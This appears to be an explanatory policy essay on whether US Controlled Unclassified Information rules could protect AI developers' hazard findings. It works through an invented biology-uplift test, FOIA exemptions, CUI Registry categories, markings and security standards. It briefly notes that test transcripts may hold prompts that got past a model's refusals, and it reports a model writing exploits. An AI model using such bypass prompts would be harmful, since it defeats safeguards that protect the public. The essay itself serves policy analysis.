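# Controlled Unclassified Information markings as an alternative to classifying AI hazard findings

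## AI hazard findings, classification and the unclassified alternative

Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) is the United States government's program for protecting sensitive information that is not classified. It covers tax records, police files, export-controlled drawings and other information that federal law requires or allows agencies to control. People who handle CUI must keep it secure and may share it only for a proper purpose, but they need no security clearance. This makes the program a candidate for protecting what AI developers learn when they test whether their models could help someone do serious harm.

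An AI hazard finding is a result showing that an AI model can cause or assist serious harm, where the details could help someone do that harm. Software flaws are the most familiar case. According to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos model flagged more than 10,000 serious and previously unknown flaws for roughly 50 partner organisations, and wrote working exploits on its own. Knowing that a model can do this helps defenders, while the list of unpatched flaws is useful to both defenders and attackers.

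### An invented finding

Biology presents the same difficulty. Suppose a developer is about to release a new model, and its safety team gives volunteers with no training in biology a written planning exercise about a dangerous biological task. Volunteers with the model do markedly better than those with only a search engine. Testers call this gain "uplift", meaning the help a model gives beyond what the user already knows.

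The developer records the finding in a one-page warning, a table of test results and a set of full transcripts. The warning states only that the model gives novices substantial help in a broad area of biology. The table has both groups' scores at each stage of the exercise, which show where the model helped most. The transcripts contain every question the volunteers typed and every answer they got. A malicious reader would gain almost nothing from the warning, a few hints from the table, and possibly a set of instructions from the transcripts. The warning is also useful to the most people, since health departments and rival developers could act on it, while perhaps a few dozen people need to read the transcripts.

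Some testers already publish results while withholding test material. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. It built the set with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier AI models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested about 30 models and reported that the best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly. Models usually answered even the questions they had flagged as potentially dangerous. Scale announced these figures and withheld the test data, though its stated reason was to keep models from learning the test.

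### What classification can reach

Classification is the government's system for information whose disclosure would damage the national defence or foreign relations of the United States. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) set the rules that were still in force in August 2026. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that oversees both classification and CUI, confirms this in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). The order defines three levels by the harm that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

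Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and other officials whom the President designates, and officials who hold a written delegation can classify information for the first time. Nobody at an AI company has this authority. A contractor who draws on classified material can carry its markings over to a new document but cannot create new classifications.

An official with the power to classify must also find that the information meets three conditions. It must fall within one of eight categories. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. The information must also be owned by, controlled by, or produced by or for the government. The hypothetical finding would probably fall within one of the categories, which include weapons of mass destruction and scientific matters relating to national security. It would probably meet the damage condition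 too.

The finding fails the order's test of government ownership, production or control, because the developer paid for the exercise and ran it with its own staff on its own computers, without any agency asking. Obama's order does not let an official classify a company's papers just because their contents are dangerous. It does require contractors, licensees and grantees who produce something they believe needs classifying to protect it and send it to the right agency, which has 30 days to decide. Some AI developers hold federal contracts, but this procedure does not cover their unrelated safety research. The order defines "information" by the same test, and a contract to supply one agency with software does not turn that research into government work.

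The position is less clear once an agency has a copy. The classification order does not define "control", and an agency could argue that it controls anything in its files. It could certainly classify its own analysis of the finding or the results of its own tests. (Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, set up a voluntary federal review of frontier models that relies on a classified measure of cyber capability.) Even on the broadest reading of "control", the original transcripts would remain on the developer's servers, and the classification order's sanctions apply only to government employees and to contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees.

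Classifying the agency's copy would also mean fewer people could read it. A reader must hold a clearance (a favourable decision on eligibility), have signed a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know the particular information. Clearances go almost entirely to US citizens. Holders may not take classified papers off official premises without authorisation, and a company that wants to keep them on its own site generally needs government approval of both the site and the people. The developer's own biosecurity staff could be unable to read the government's assessment of their work. Obama's order has an emergency provision that lets an agency head disclose classified information to uncleared people to meet an imminent threat to life. That would help in an outbreak, but it is a poor basis for routine work on a model's safeguards.

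Two statutes cover private information that the executive order does not. The Atomic Energy Act covers "Restricted Data", which is broadly information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production and use of nuclear material, regardless of who produced the information. The Invention Secrecy Act allows the government to impose secrecy on a patent application, even one in which it has no ownership interest. A finding that a model could help design a nuclear weapon might well contain Restricted Data. The biological finding would not, and the Invention Secrecy Act would apply to it only if the developer tried to patent something in it.

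### How CUI arose

Agencies also hold a great deal of unclassified information that they have reason to protect, and for decades they created their own markings for it. "For Official Use Only" and "Sensitive But Unclassified" were among the best known. According to the Center for Effective Government's *New Executive Order Reforms Controlled Unclassified Information*, a 2009 report identified more than 100 such categories, many without a clear public definition. Some were based on legislation, while agencies had created others because they felt a need for them.

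*Executive Order 13556* (Obama, 2010) called agencies' separate policies and markings for sensitive unclassified information an "inefficient, confusing patchwork". Agencies protected similar documents in different ways and sometimes refused to share them with other agencies that needed them. The policies behind the markings were often hidden from the public. The order put the National Archives in charge of a single replacement, Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI). Each agency had 180 days to review its markings, propose the categories it wanted to keep, and identify the law, regulation or government-wide policy that justified each one. The Archives would then publish the approved categories in a public registry. If there was significant doubt about whether information should be CUI, agencies were to leave it unmarked.

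The binding regulation, 32 CFR Part 2002, took six years. ISOO (2016) published a draft in May 2015, received 245 comments, and brought the final rule into force on 14 November 2016. Universities and research bodies objected to the cost of securing their computers to the required standard. ISOO answered that it would make no sense to require the government to protect information but let the people it shared it with leave it unprotected. The same reasoning applies to AI companies that receive CUI from an agency, and they must also pay to meet the standard.

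The old markings have been slow to disappear. UCOR, an Energy Department clean-up contractor, scheduled its move from "Official Use Only" to CUI for 1 September 2026. On 2 September, ISOO (2026) issued a notice reminding agencies that the 2010 order requires all of them to have a CUI program, and setting out what each program must contain.

Officials have also changed how they describe the program's purpose. When the order came out, Aftergood (2010), in *A New Policy on Controlled Unclassified Info*, described CUI as information restricted for privacy, commercial, law enforcement and certain other reasons "besides national security". ISOO similarly wrote in the 2016 rule that there was no such thing as unclassified national security information. By June 2026, ISOO (2026) was combining its notices on classification and CUI, explaining that both kinds of information have national security implications.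 An AI hazard finding fits the newer description much better than the older one. However, the announcement concerned how guidance is numbered and did not expand what agencies may mark as CUI.

### What CUI offers, and the main doubt

The main attraction of CUI for AI findings is the range of people who can read it. Commenters on the 2016 rule asked whether access would be limited to citizens or people with clearances, and ISOO declined to impose any general limit of that kind. Some laws restrict access to particular categories, but otherwise agencies decide who gets access, and they may include people outside government who have a lawful government purpose for using the information. ISOO's examples of necessary sharing included work with health organisations, locally and around the world, to contain epidemics. An agency that held the developer's table as CUI could therefore discuss it with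 a state laboratory, a university virologist or the developer's engineers without first getting them clearances.

The main doubt is whether the finding can be CUI at all. When ISOO issued the CUI rule, it stated that the definition excludes information that private bodies generate for themselves and do not create, collect or hold for the federal government. Classification law has a very similar ownership problem. When the safety team finishes its exercise, the warning, the table and the transcripts are private company papers, so marking them "CUI" would have no legal effect. An agency's copy is more likely to qualify, provided that some law, regulation or government-wide policy calls for control of that kind of information. ISOO's September 2026 notice also ties sanctions for misuse to the specific authority behind the CUI. So an agency could mark its copy of the transcripts correctly and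 still have no power under the CUI rule to stop one of the developer's employees from posting the originals online.

### The Freedom of Information Act

Sending the finding to an agency also exposes it to the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), under which anyone may request agency records and agencies may withhold only what falls under a listed exemption. The Act does not apply to the developer's own files. There are nine exemptions, of which four matter most here:

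- Exemption 1 covers information that the government has properly classified under an executive order.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another statute shields from disclosure.
- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that an agency has obtained from outside, for example from a company.
- Exemption 5 covers communications within the government that a court would treat as privileged, such as policy drafts and legal advice.

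CUI is not one of the listed exemptions. Under Obama's 2010 order, a document's CUI status has no bearing on decisions under disclosure laws, so an agency that receives a request for the transcripts has to find an exemption that fits their contents. Agencies often claim more than one. In a 2025 case that the Department of Justice (2025) summarised, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence defended its withholdings under both the classification rules and a statute protecting intelligence sources and methods. An agency may also classify a document after someone has requested it, if the document meets the ordinary conditions for classification, has never been officially released, and receives personal attention from the agency's head, deputy head or senior classification official.

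A lawsuit over the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing AI models shows how much an agency can withhold with these exemptions. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework in August 2026 and sued the following month, as Allen (2026) announced on its behalf in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The group asked for an order releasing everything unclassified. A White House spokesperson replied that being unclassified did not oblige the government to "broadcast" something to everyone, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the records, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

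*White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), published by the little-known site Bot Mutiny, gives the fullest account of the refusal, based on the government's letter and index. The government withheld 30 records, 60 pages in all. It claimed Exemptions 1, 3 and 5 for the seven-page framework. It claimed Exemptions 1, 3 and 4 for 28 messages to AI developers about which partners could have early access to a model, saying the names came from confidential customer lists submitted for national security purposes. It cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 under Exemption 3. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims by 6 November.

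## When a company's AI finding becomes Controlled Unclassified Information

Information must pass two tests to be CUI. The government must have the information, or someone else must create or hold it for the government. A law, regulation or government-wide policy must also require or permit agencies to control it. Both tests come from 32 CFR 2002.4 and are repeated in the *CUI Glossary* of the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA). Classified information can never be CUI, so if an agency classified its copy of the developer's transcripts, that copy would no longer be CUI.

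### Which copies can qualify

The developer's own copy of the finding is not Controlled Unclassified Information. The definition excludes "information a non-executive branch entity possesses and maintains in its own systems", provided the information did not come from an agency and nobody created or held it for one. A private company is a non-executive branch entity, and the developer ran its biology exercise for its own purposes, so the exclusion covers the warning, the table and the transcripts on its servers.

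The CUI program therefore does not protect the original transcripts. It does not require the developer to encrypt them, to limit which employees can open them or to tell anyone if a hacker copies them. Only something like an employment contract might stop the developer's staff from posting them online. The program would also impose no duties on a consultancy that ran the exercise for the developer, or on a rival that repeated the exercise and got the same result.

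Sending a copy to the government probably does not change the status of the originals. The exclusion refers to "information" and does not mention copies, so an agency that has the transcripts might argue that the developer now holds information an agency possesses. But the originals did not come from an agency, and the developer generated them for itself. Even if the agency won the argument, the regulation would not bind the developer directly. Under its *Purpose and scope* section in the Code of Federal Regulations, the regulation applies to recipients outside the executive branch only through agreements, such as contracts, grants and memoranda of understanding.

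The possession test is easier to meet than the ownership test for classification. The agency's own copy passes as soon as it arrives, even if the developer emailed the transcripts to CAISI unasked. If CAISI then handled them carelessly, the developer could not sue under the CUI rule, because the rule creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. The developer would have to rely on some other law.

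If an agency such as CAISI had instead paid the developer to measure how much its model helps novices, the developer would have created the results for the government, and they could be CUI even while they stayed on the developer's own computers. But an unrelated federal contract would not turn the rest of the company's research into CUI. Under the regulation, a company that stores or collects federal information does so "on behalf of an agency" only if this work is more than incidental to supplying a product or service. A developer that sold an agency access to its chatbot and ran its usual pre-release tests on the same model would probably fall outside the definition.

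Contractors often struggle to identify CUI, according to Mondaq's *New ISOO Guidance Directs Federal Agencies To Provide More CUI Guidance*. ISOO's notice of September 2026 requires agencies to give each prime contractor a process for identifying CUI in information the contractor itself develops. A proposed change to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rules, would go further by requiring the agency to list a contract's CUI on a standard form, according to National Law Review's description of the June 2026 draft in *CUI, FOCI, Quantum, and CMMC* (2026). The contractor would have to protect only what the form listed, with a separate procedure for CUI that turned up later or without markings. The rule would cover commercial contracts, except those for off-the-shelf products. Starks (2026), in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*, reported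 on 7 October that the rules were close to completion. An agency commissioning a study of novice uplift would have to fill in the form before anyone knew whether the results were dangerous, so the procedure for later discoveries could matter a good deal.

An agency's analysis can also be CUI after it reaches the developer. Suppose CAISI's biologists studied the transcripts, worked out which of the model's answers would work in a real laboratory, and sent the developer their report. The exclusion for private information does not cover the report because it came from an agency. The developer's duty to protect it would come from an agreement. Under the regulation, agencies should put such an agreement in writing whenever feasible before they share CUI outside the executive branch. ISOO's *CUI Notice 2018-01* (2018) offers guidance on drafting agreements outside the purchasing rules, which would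 suit a developer that cooperates with CAISI voluntarily. ISOO also publishes a template nondisclosure agreement that agencies may use.

The developer would then have two sets of files with overlapping contents. It could publish its own transcripts, but it could not freely pass on the CAISI report that quoted them. The regulation refers to restating or paraphrasing CUI in a new document as "re-use". If a safety engineer summarised CAISI's conclusions in an internal memo, the memo would contain CUI too. The developer would need to track which ideas in its files had come from the government.

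### Why an agency needs an authority

An agency that holds the transcripts must still find a law, regulation or government-wide policy that lets it control them. A statute can do this indirectly, for example by making a type of information "exempt from" a disclosure requirement or by providing that an agency "may" release it. An agency's general power to make decisions or assess risks is not enough. Even if CAISI's experts all agreed that the transcripts were extremely dangerous, their judgement would not make the transcripts CUI. Classification depends much more on this kind of judgement.

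The authority can be a government-wide policy instead of a statute. ISOO's September notice gives the example of a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. A policy that CAISI wrote for its own staff would not qualify, because it would apply only to CAISI.

For the same reason, an agency cannot create a category called "AI hazard information" on its own. A category exists only once ISOO has approved it and listed it in the CUI Registry, a public website. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires the Registry to cite the legal basis for each category. The Department of Commerce (2019), which CAISI belongs to, describes the Registry as the authoritative reference for all CUI categories and markings. The General Services Administration (2024), which manages federal buildings and much federal purchasing, tells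 its staff that nobody may label uncontrolled information as CUI and that adding a category requires an authority under which the information should be protected. An official who marked the transcripts as CUI without such an authority would be misusing the program, since the regulation's definition of misuse includes marking information that does not qualify.

The agency could not use a marking of its own instead, because the regulation forbids agencies from putting safeguarding or sharing controls on unclassified information unless those controls are consistent with the CUI program. Nextgov's *NARA preps for new info control rules* (2015) reported that at a public meeting John Fitzpatrick, then ISOO's director, called the old practice of agency-made labels "allowing a thousand flowers to bloom". He also said that the CUI rules were not meant to create new categories of information to keep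 from the public. If no authority covers the transcripts, they are "uncontrolled unclassified information". CAISI must still follow federal computer security law when it stores them, but it cannot place CUI restrictions on them.

The authority also determines how an agency must handle the information. If a law requires control but gives no details, the information is CUI Basic and the program's uniform rules apply. If the law specifies controls, the information is CUI Specified, and the agency follows those controls and uses the Basic rules to fill any gaps. Specified controls can be stricter than Basic ones or just different.

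### Searching the Registry

The Registry has no AI category. NARA's full list had 126 entries in March 2026, and none mentions artificial intelligence. A June 2026 copy of the change log in NARA's *CUI Registry* goes back to 2017 and shows no AI category being added. The last new category was Operations Security, in April 2020.

An existing category might still cover part of the finding. The table below gives the likeliest candidates.

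| Category | Authority | Basic or Specified | Warning | Table of results | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Proprietary Business Information | Depends on the submission; the Trade Secrets Act, 18 USC 1905, is a likely basis | Both | Weak match | Good match | Good match |
| Information Systems Vulnerability Information | 44 USC 3554 and 3555(f) | Basic | No | No | No, unless they reveal how to attack a computer system |
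| Export Controlled | Export control laws and regulations | Both | No | Unlikely | Possible, if they contain controlled technical information |
| Export Controlled Research | 15 CFR 734.8(b) | Basic | No | Unlikely | Possible, for some research results |
| Biological security | None: no such category exists | Neither | No | No | No |

Proprietary business information is the best match. According to NARA's *CUI Category* page, it covers information about a company's products and activities, including trade secrets and "product research and development". The table, the transcripts and the one-page warning are all product research, but the developer wants health departments and rival companies to read the warning, which makes it hard to call confidential.

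The law behind the agency's claim determines whether its copy would be Basic or Specified. For a finding that a company volunteers, a likely basis is the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. NARA's *CUI Category* page for statistical information lists the Act as a Basic authority and as a source of penalties.

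However, this category protects the company's commercial interests, and danger to the public is irrelevant to it. If the developer published the transcripts, the agency would lose its reason for controlling them, however hazardous they were. The category also works poorly for dangers the government discovers itself. Suppose CAISI downloaded a freely available model and found that it gave novices just as much help. The results would relate to a company's product, as the category's description requires, but no company would have given CAISI a secret to keep. DoD's *General Proprietary Business Information* entry, in its own registry, includes a warning notice that limits the use of such information to evaluation, or to the terms of a loan or financial assistance agreement, which suggests that it was written for ordinary business applications.

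The category called information systems vulnerability information would suit some AI findings about cybersecurity. NARA's *CUI Category* page for it covers information that could harm information systems if left unprotected. The list of software flaws that Claude Mythos found would match this description well. Both of the category's legal authorities come from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, which deals with the security of federal agencies' information and systems, so an agency could apply the category more easily to flaws in software that agencies use than to flaws that affect only private companies.

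The biological finding does not fit, because the transcripts contain questions and answers about biology. They could include prompts that got past the model's refusals, which someone might describe as a vulnerability in an information system, but the resulting harm would be to people rather than to the system. The argument would be stronger if a federal agency ran the model and the same prompts could make it leak data or misuse its tools.

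Export controls restrict sending certain technical information abroad or sharing it with foreign nationals. Whether they cover the transcripts would depend on what the model told the volunteers. General advice about planning laboratory work probably would not be covered, but detailed instructions for producing a dangerous agent might be. The table of scores would reveal little technical information, and the warning would reveal none. The Registry has a separate category for export-controlled research. In 2017, NARA updated the category's legal authority to 15 CFR 734.8(b), part of the Commerce Department's rules on when research results are free of export controls.

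If the transcripts did contain export-controlled information, the developer would have to obey export law whether or not an agency had a copy. Export law would restrict what the developer could do with its originals, which CUI cannot do. But a duty not to export the transcripts is much narrower than a duty to keep them secret, and it would not necessarily stop an American employee from showing them to another American.

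The Registry has no category for biological security. Genetic Information and Health Information are in its privacy group, and Agriculture is in its intelligence group. Several other categories protect nuclear, chemical and transport security information, and another covers infrastructure information that companies voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security (PCII). None of these clearly fits a biology exercise. Privacy categories could cover the volunteers' names, but CAISI could remove the names and still have the dangerous material.

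So CAISI could probably justify protecting its copies of the table and the transcripts as business information. It would have more difficulty justifying this for the warning or for a biological finding from its own tests. This matters less for the warning, because the developer wants people to read it anyway.

### Adding a category

An agency that wants a new category must apply to ISOO under a 2018 procedure, summarised in NARA's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) Guidance*. The agency tells ISOO which category it wants and describes its plans to develop a law, regulation or government-wide policy to support it. If the two cannot agree, the dispute can be appealed to the President through the director of OMB, according to NARA's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* overview.

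When the law changes, ISOO can add the new authority to an existing category instead of creating a new one. It did this in September 2022, when it added 10 CFR 1004.13 to the category for critical energy infrastructure information. That is the most recent entry in the change log. If OMB issued a policy or Congress passed a statute protecting AI hazard findings, ISOO could give the findings their own category or put them under an existing one.

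Any new category would probably be CUI Basic. According to ISOO's *Michael D. Thomas Appointed Director of the Information Security Oversight Office*, agencies must coordinate all new authorities with ISOO and would need a very strong reason to depart from the Basic protections. ISOO accepted older rules into the program with their special requirements, but has started working with agencies to bring those rules closer to the common standard. An agency that wanted unusually strict handling for AI transcripts could expect resistance.

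Provisional categories can temporarily cover information that seems to need protection but has no law, regulation or policy behind it. ISOO explained in NARA's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) Notice 2013-01* (2013) that agencies had proposed categories that deserved protection but lacked this authority, and that the drafters of the 2010 order had not foreseen such gaps.

Under the 2013 procedure, an agency had to show a legitimate need for the category and commit to completing a suitable regulation or government-wide policy within 12 months. ISOO could grant extensions. With provisional approval, the agency could include the category in its plans, but ISOO would not enter it in the Registry until the new authority was final. A 2018 notice replaced this procedure and lets agencies protect the information while they develop the authority. ISOO still listed that notice as current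 in November 2026.

ISOO created nine provisional categories in September 2018, and all nine were still in the Registry in March 2026. None concerns AI or biology. One of them, operations security information, covers unclassified information that could reveal the government's intentions or capabilities, according to NARA's *CUI Category* page. It might apply to part of CAISI's analysis, such as a passage on which biological threats the government would struggle to detect, but it would not naturally apply to the developer's transcripts. ISOO has since created a permanent category for operations security, and it tells agencies to follow a permanent category's requirements wherever a provisional one overlaps with it.

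The Commerce Department could therefore ask ISOO for a provisional AI category on CAISI's behalf. The department would have to identify the information and have a credible plan for obtaining a permanent authority. The 2018 categories suggest that provisional protection might last for years, but no new ones have been created since then, so it is hard to predict how ISOO would treat a request.

### Challenging a designation

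Authorised holders, meaning people and organisations that the regulation permits to handle CUI, can dispute its status under section 2002.50 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021). A holder who believes in good faith that a designation is wrong should tell the agency that supplied the information. The agency must respond promptly and let the holder explain the objection, and the holder can remain anonymous. The holder should follow the existing markings until the agency decides.

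Holders can also report missing markings. A state laboratory that received the transcripts from CAISI without a marking could ask whether someone had forgotten it. ISOO's September notice requires agencies to share their decisions with all authorised holders, including those in other agencies, so that everyone treats the information the same way.

The developer could use this procedure if CAISI sent back a report marked only "CUI". That marking is acceptable for a Basic category, but it does not show which category applies or which law supports it. The developer could ask CAISI for both. If CAISI replied that the report was information systems vulnerability information, the developer could object that it was about biology. A successful challenge might let the developer discuss the report with an outside virologist more easily, though CAISI could respond by choosing a category that fits better.

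CAISI's own department would make the decision, and the CUI regulation would give the developer no right to take the matter to court. Someone who had never received the report, such as a journalist, would not be an authorised holder and would normally have to request it under FOIA.

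## Marking, storing and sharing a controlled finding

If CAISI treats its copy of the finding as proprietary business information under the Trade Secrets Act, the copy is CUI Basic. CAISI must then mark it, store it securely and decide who else can have it. The warning is assumed for now to qualify too, though the case for it is weaker.

### Marking the documents

A document containing CUI needs a banner at the top of its pages. CAISI could use this one for the transcripts:

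**CUI//PROPIN//DL ONLY**

Double slashes separate the three parts. "CUI" is the control marking, which every banner must have. The Code of Federal Regulations also allows "CONTROLLED", and an agency can tell its staff to use only one of the two. "PROPIN" is the Registry's abbreviation for general proprietary business information. "DL ONLY" is a limited dissemination control, an approved marking that narrows who may receive CUI. It restricts the transcripts to the people and organisations on an attached list.

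The category is optional for CUI Basic unless the agency's own policy requires it. ISOO (2021) stated in training slides that a Basic document needs only the control marking, so CAISI could mark the table of results simply "CUI". The shorter banner would not show a recipient why CAISI was protecting the table.

The banner marking for Specified information must include its category, with the prefix "SP-". ISOO's *CUI Marking Handbook* (2016) explains that the prefix alerts readers to different handling rules. Specified categories come before Basic ones in the banner, and each group is alphabetical. If the transcripts also contained technical information covered by a Specified export-control law, their banner would be CUI//SP-EXPT/PROPIN//DL ONLY.

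The banner has to cover all the CUI in a document and must be the same on each page that contains any. If CAISI put the warning and the transcripts in one file, a controlled warning would get the transcripts' restrictive banner. CAISI could avoid this by keeping them in separate files. It could also mark controlled paragraphs "(CUI)" and the rest "(U)", which the regulation encourages but does not require. A colleague could then copy the uncontrolled paragraphs into a public notice without guessing which ones were safe.

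Paragraph markings become compulsory when a document contains both CUI and classified information. One classified paragraph about a foreign weapons programme would also bar uncleared readers from the whole report, so CAISI would do better to put that paragraph in a separate document.

The first page must identify the agency that designated the information as CUI. A letterhead or a line such as "Controlled by: CAISI, Department of Commerce" is enough. The handbook urges agencies to add contact details, which would help a recipient challenge the marking. CAISI can send the documents by ordinary post or courier, addressed to a specific recipient, with no CUI marking on the outside of the envelope. Any covering letter must mention the enclosed CUI.

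The handling rules still apply when someone forgets the banner. When ISOO issued the rule, it warned that a contractor that knows what kinds of CUI to expect from an agency could be responsible for protecting an unmarked document. Labels such as "Draft" are allowed outside the banner, but they cannot restrict who sees a document.

### Choosing a limited dissemination control

To restrict who receives CUI, agencies must use the controls on NARA's list or those in a Specified category's governing law. The table below lists NARA's controls and how each might apply to the finding.

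| Marking | Who may receive the information | Possible use for the finding |
|---|---|---|
| FED ONLY | Executive branch employees and armed forces personnel | CAISI's internal analysis, if the developer does not need it |
| FEDCON | The same people, plus federal contractors who need it for their contract | Transcripts that CAISI has hired a laboratory to assess |
| NOCON | No federal contractors; state, local and tribal employees may receive it | Little use, because many experts and AI companies hold federal contracts |
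| DL ONLY | Only people and organisations on an attached list | The transcripts |
| NOFORN | No foreign governments, foreign or international organisations, or non-US citizens | Transcripts, if foreign access is the main worry |
| REL TO | The United States and the foreign countries or international organisations named | The table, if CAISI shares it with an allied government |
| DISPLAY ONLY | Named foreign recipients may see the information but not keep a copy | A briefing on the transcripts for an allied government |
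| RELIDO | Foreign disclosure officials may decide on further release of intelligence | None, unless an eligible intelligence agency produced the material |
| Attorney-Client | The lawyer, the lawyer's agents and the client | Legal advice to CAISI about the finding |
| Attorney-WP | The same group, for material that lawyers prepare in their work | CAISI lawyers' notes for a lawsuit over the finding |

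The warning should have no limited dissemination control, because it is meant to reach health departments and other AI developers, and FED ONLY or FEDCON would keep it from most of them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's CUI training lists both as controls that restrict sharing outside the executive branch. If the developer agreed, CAISI could also publish the warning.

The table of results could also be marked without a dissemination control, because it reveals only hints about where the model helped most and CAISI might want comments from people it cannot identify in advance. A plain "CUI" banner would let CAISI consult them one at a time. If CAISI wanted to share the table with the British government alone, it could write "REL TO USA, GBR".

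DL ONLY suits the transcripts because perhaps a few dozen people need to read them. CAISI could list two of its own biologists, a university virologist and the developer's safeguards team by name. Listing a whole company or university would be quicker but would let that organisation choose the readers. DL ONLY replaces any other limited dissemination control on the document, so CAISI could include a foreign scientist without a conflicting NOFORN marking. It cannot override a law that forbids the sharing.

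Only the agency that designated the information may apply these controls. A state laboratory that wanted to add NOFORN to CAISI's table would have to ask CAISI. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) keeps these controls separate from any that a Specified law requires or permits. It also discourages unnecessary limits, so an official who still has significant doubt about applying a control after consulting agency policy should not apply it.

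### Who may see it

If no law or limited dissemination control restricts access, it depends on whether sharing the finding serves a "lawful government purpose". NARA defines this as any activity that the US government authorises or recognises as within its own legal powers or those of bodies outside the executive branch, such as state police. CAISI's research on model safeguards would clearly count, as would a state laboratory's preparations for an outbreak. The developer's engineers would probably qualify if CAISI wanted them to fix the model, but a rival company that only wanted to learn the developer's testing methods probably would not.

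The person sharing the information judges whether doing so will further the government's purpose. According to ISOO, senders must believe it will, but they do not have to guarantee it. They must also reasonably expect that an outside recipient has permission to receive CUI and understands the basics of handling it.

A good reason to see CUI does not give someone the right to see it. ISOO's draft rule made sharing the default wherever a lawful government purpose existed, but agencies objected, and the final rule says only that they "should" share. CAISI could therefore refuse to show the transcripts to a virologist whose research would plainly benefit from them.

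The need-to-know test for Secret documents is similar to the test for CUI, but the government also investigates a reader's background before granting a clearance, including any criminal record, financial problems and foreign contacts. Access to CUI requires no such investigation. Most federal employees go through some background check to get their jobs, so the difference matters most for recipients outside government.

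If one of the developer's engineers asked to read CAISI's report on the transcripts, CAISI would know the engineer's job title but might not know that the engineer had large debts, was secretly working for a foreign intelligence service or had thought about carrying out an attack. Clearance investigations miss some of these people too, but the CUI rule does not require anyone to look for them.

CAISI probably could not require a clearance-style investigation in its agreement with the developer, because the regulation forbids agencies from adding handling requirements that the CUI program does not permit. But CAISI has wide discretion over whether to share the report at all, so it could share it only with a short list of people it already knows and trusts. This might be the most useful protection the program offers for the most dangerous parts of the transcripts.

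Foreign nationals benefit most from the lack of vetting, because they can rarely get clearances and AI laboratories employ many of them. Under CUI Basic, a Canadian researcher who designed the biology exercise could read CAISI's report on the same terms as an American colleague.

NOFORN would exclude the Canadian researcher. It would also exclude permanent US residents, because it bars everyone who is not a US citizen. Export-control law, which restricts foreign access to technical information, treats permanent residents as "US persons", so NOFORN can be stricter than that law. If the transcripts contained export-controlled information, the developer might need a licence to show it to the Canadian researcher, even if CAISI's banner allowed it.

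### Rooms and paper copies

The CUI regulation requires a "controlled environment", not a secure facility. NARA defines this as any space that an authorised holder considers to have adequate physical or procedural controls. Contractors worried that open-plan offices would not qualify. ISOO answered that a cubicle would qualify if the employee kept control of the CUI inside it. The employee could close the file or start a screen saver when someone walked in, and lock the papers in a drawer before leaving. Cubicle walls do not block sound, so ISOO suggested holding conversations about CUI in the separate rooms that many offices already have for performance appraisals and other private discussions.

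Outside a controlled environment, the holder must keep CUI documents under direct control or behind at least one physical barrier. A CAISI biologist could apparently take printed transcripts home in a locked briefcase, if agency policy allowed it. Holders may copy CUI for a lawful government purpose, but they must use a machine that doesn't retain the data or that the agency wipes afterwards. When an agency destroys CUI, it must make sure nobody can read or recover it.

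These precautions are reasonable for a tax file but look weak for transcripts that might contain instructions for making a dangerous biological agent, since a visitor with a phone could photograph the important pages in a minute or two. CAISI could store its copy in a safe, or use any other protection it already has for classified documents, because the regulation accepts those protections as sufficient for CUI.

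### Computer systems

Federal computer systems must protect CUI Basic at the "moderate" level of confidentiality or higher. The federal standard FIPS 199 defines the levels by how much harm a breach could cause, with low for limited harm, moderate for serious harm, and high for severe or catastrophic harm. Every federal system must meet at least the low level, so the CUI rule raises the minimum by one level. Under these definitions, transcripts that could help someone cause an epidemic seem to belong at the high level.

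Under the Code of Federal Regulations, CAISI may use the high level on its own systems and may agree on a higher level with another agency or an outside recipient. It cannot impose a higher level without the recipient's agreement, but it could withhold the transcripts until the recipient agreed. CAISI could, however, apply its internal requirements to the system of a cloud company that stored files on its behalf, because the regulation treats such a system as federal.

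When the developer keeps CAISI's report on its own servers, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standard SP 800-171 usually applies. NIST wrote it for CUI on computer systems outside government. Agencies must use it when they set security requirements for these systems, unless the law behind a Specified category sets other security rules or the parties agree to something stricter.

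NIST published Revision 3 of SP 800-171 in May 2024. Revision 2 had 110 requirements in 14 groups, and Revision 3 has 97 in 17. NIST combined some of the older requirements, so the smaller number does not necessarily mean less work. ISOO's 2016 rule incorporated the original edition, dated June 2015, and NARA must publish a notice before it can enforce a different one. An agreement between CAISI and the developer should therefore state which revision applies.

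Three of the requirements show what the standard would mean for a developer:

- The company must use multifactor authentication, so an engineer would need something like a security key as well as a password.
- It must label storage media such as USB drives with the necessary CUI markings and distribution limits, a requirement that Secureframe, a compliance software company, lists as number 3.8.4.
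- It must screen people before letting them use a system that contains CUI.

The screening requirement partly fills the gap in vetting, but it leaves much of the method to the company. An ordinary pre-employment check might satisfy it, and the government would not conduct the investigation or see the results. The requirement would not apply to an agency employee who was handed a paper copy.

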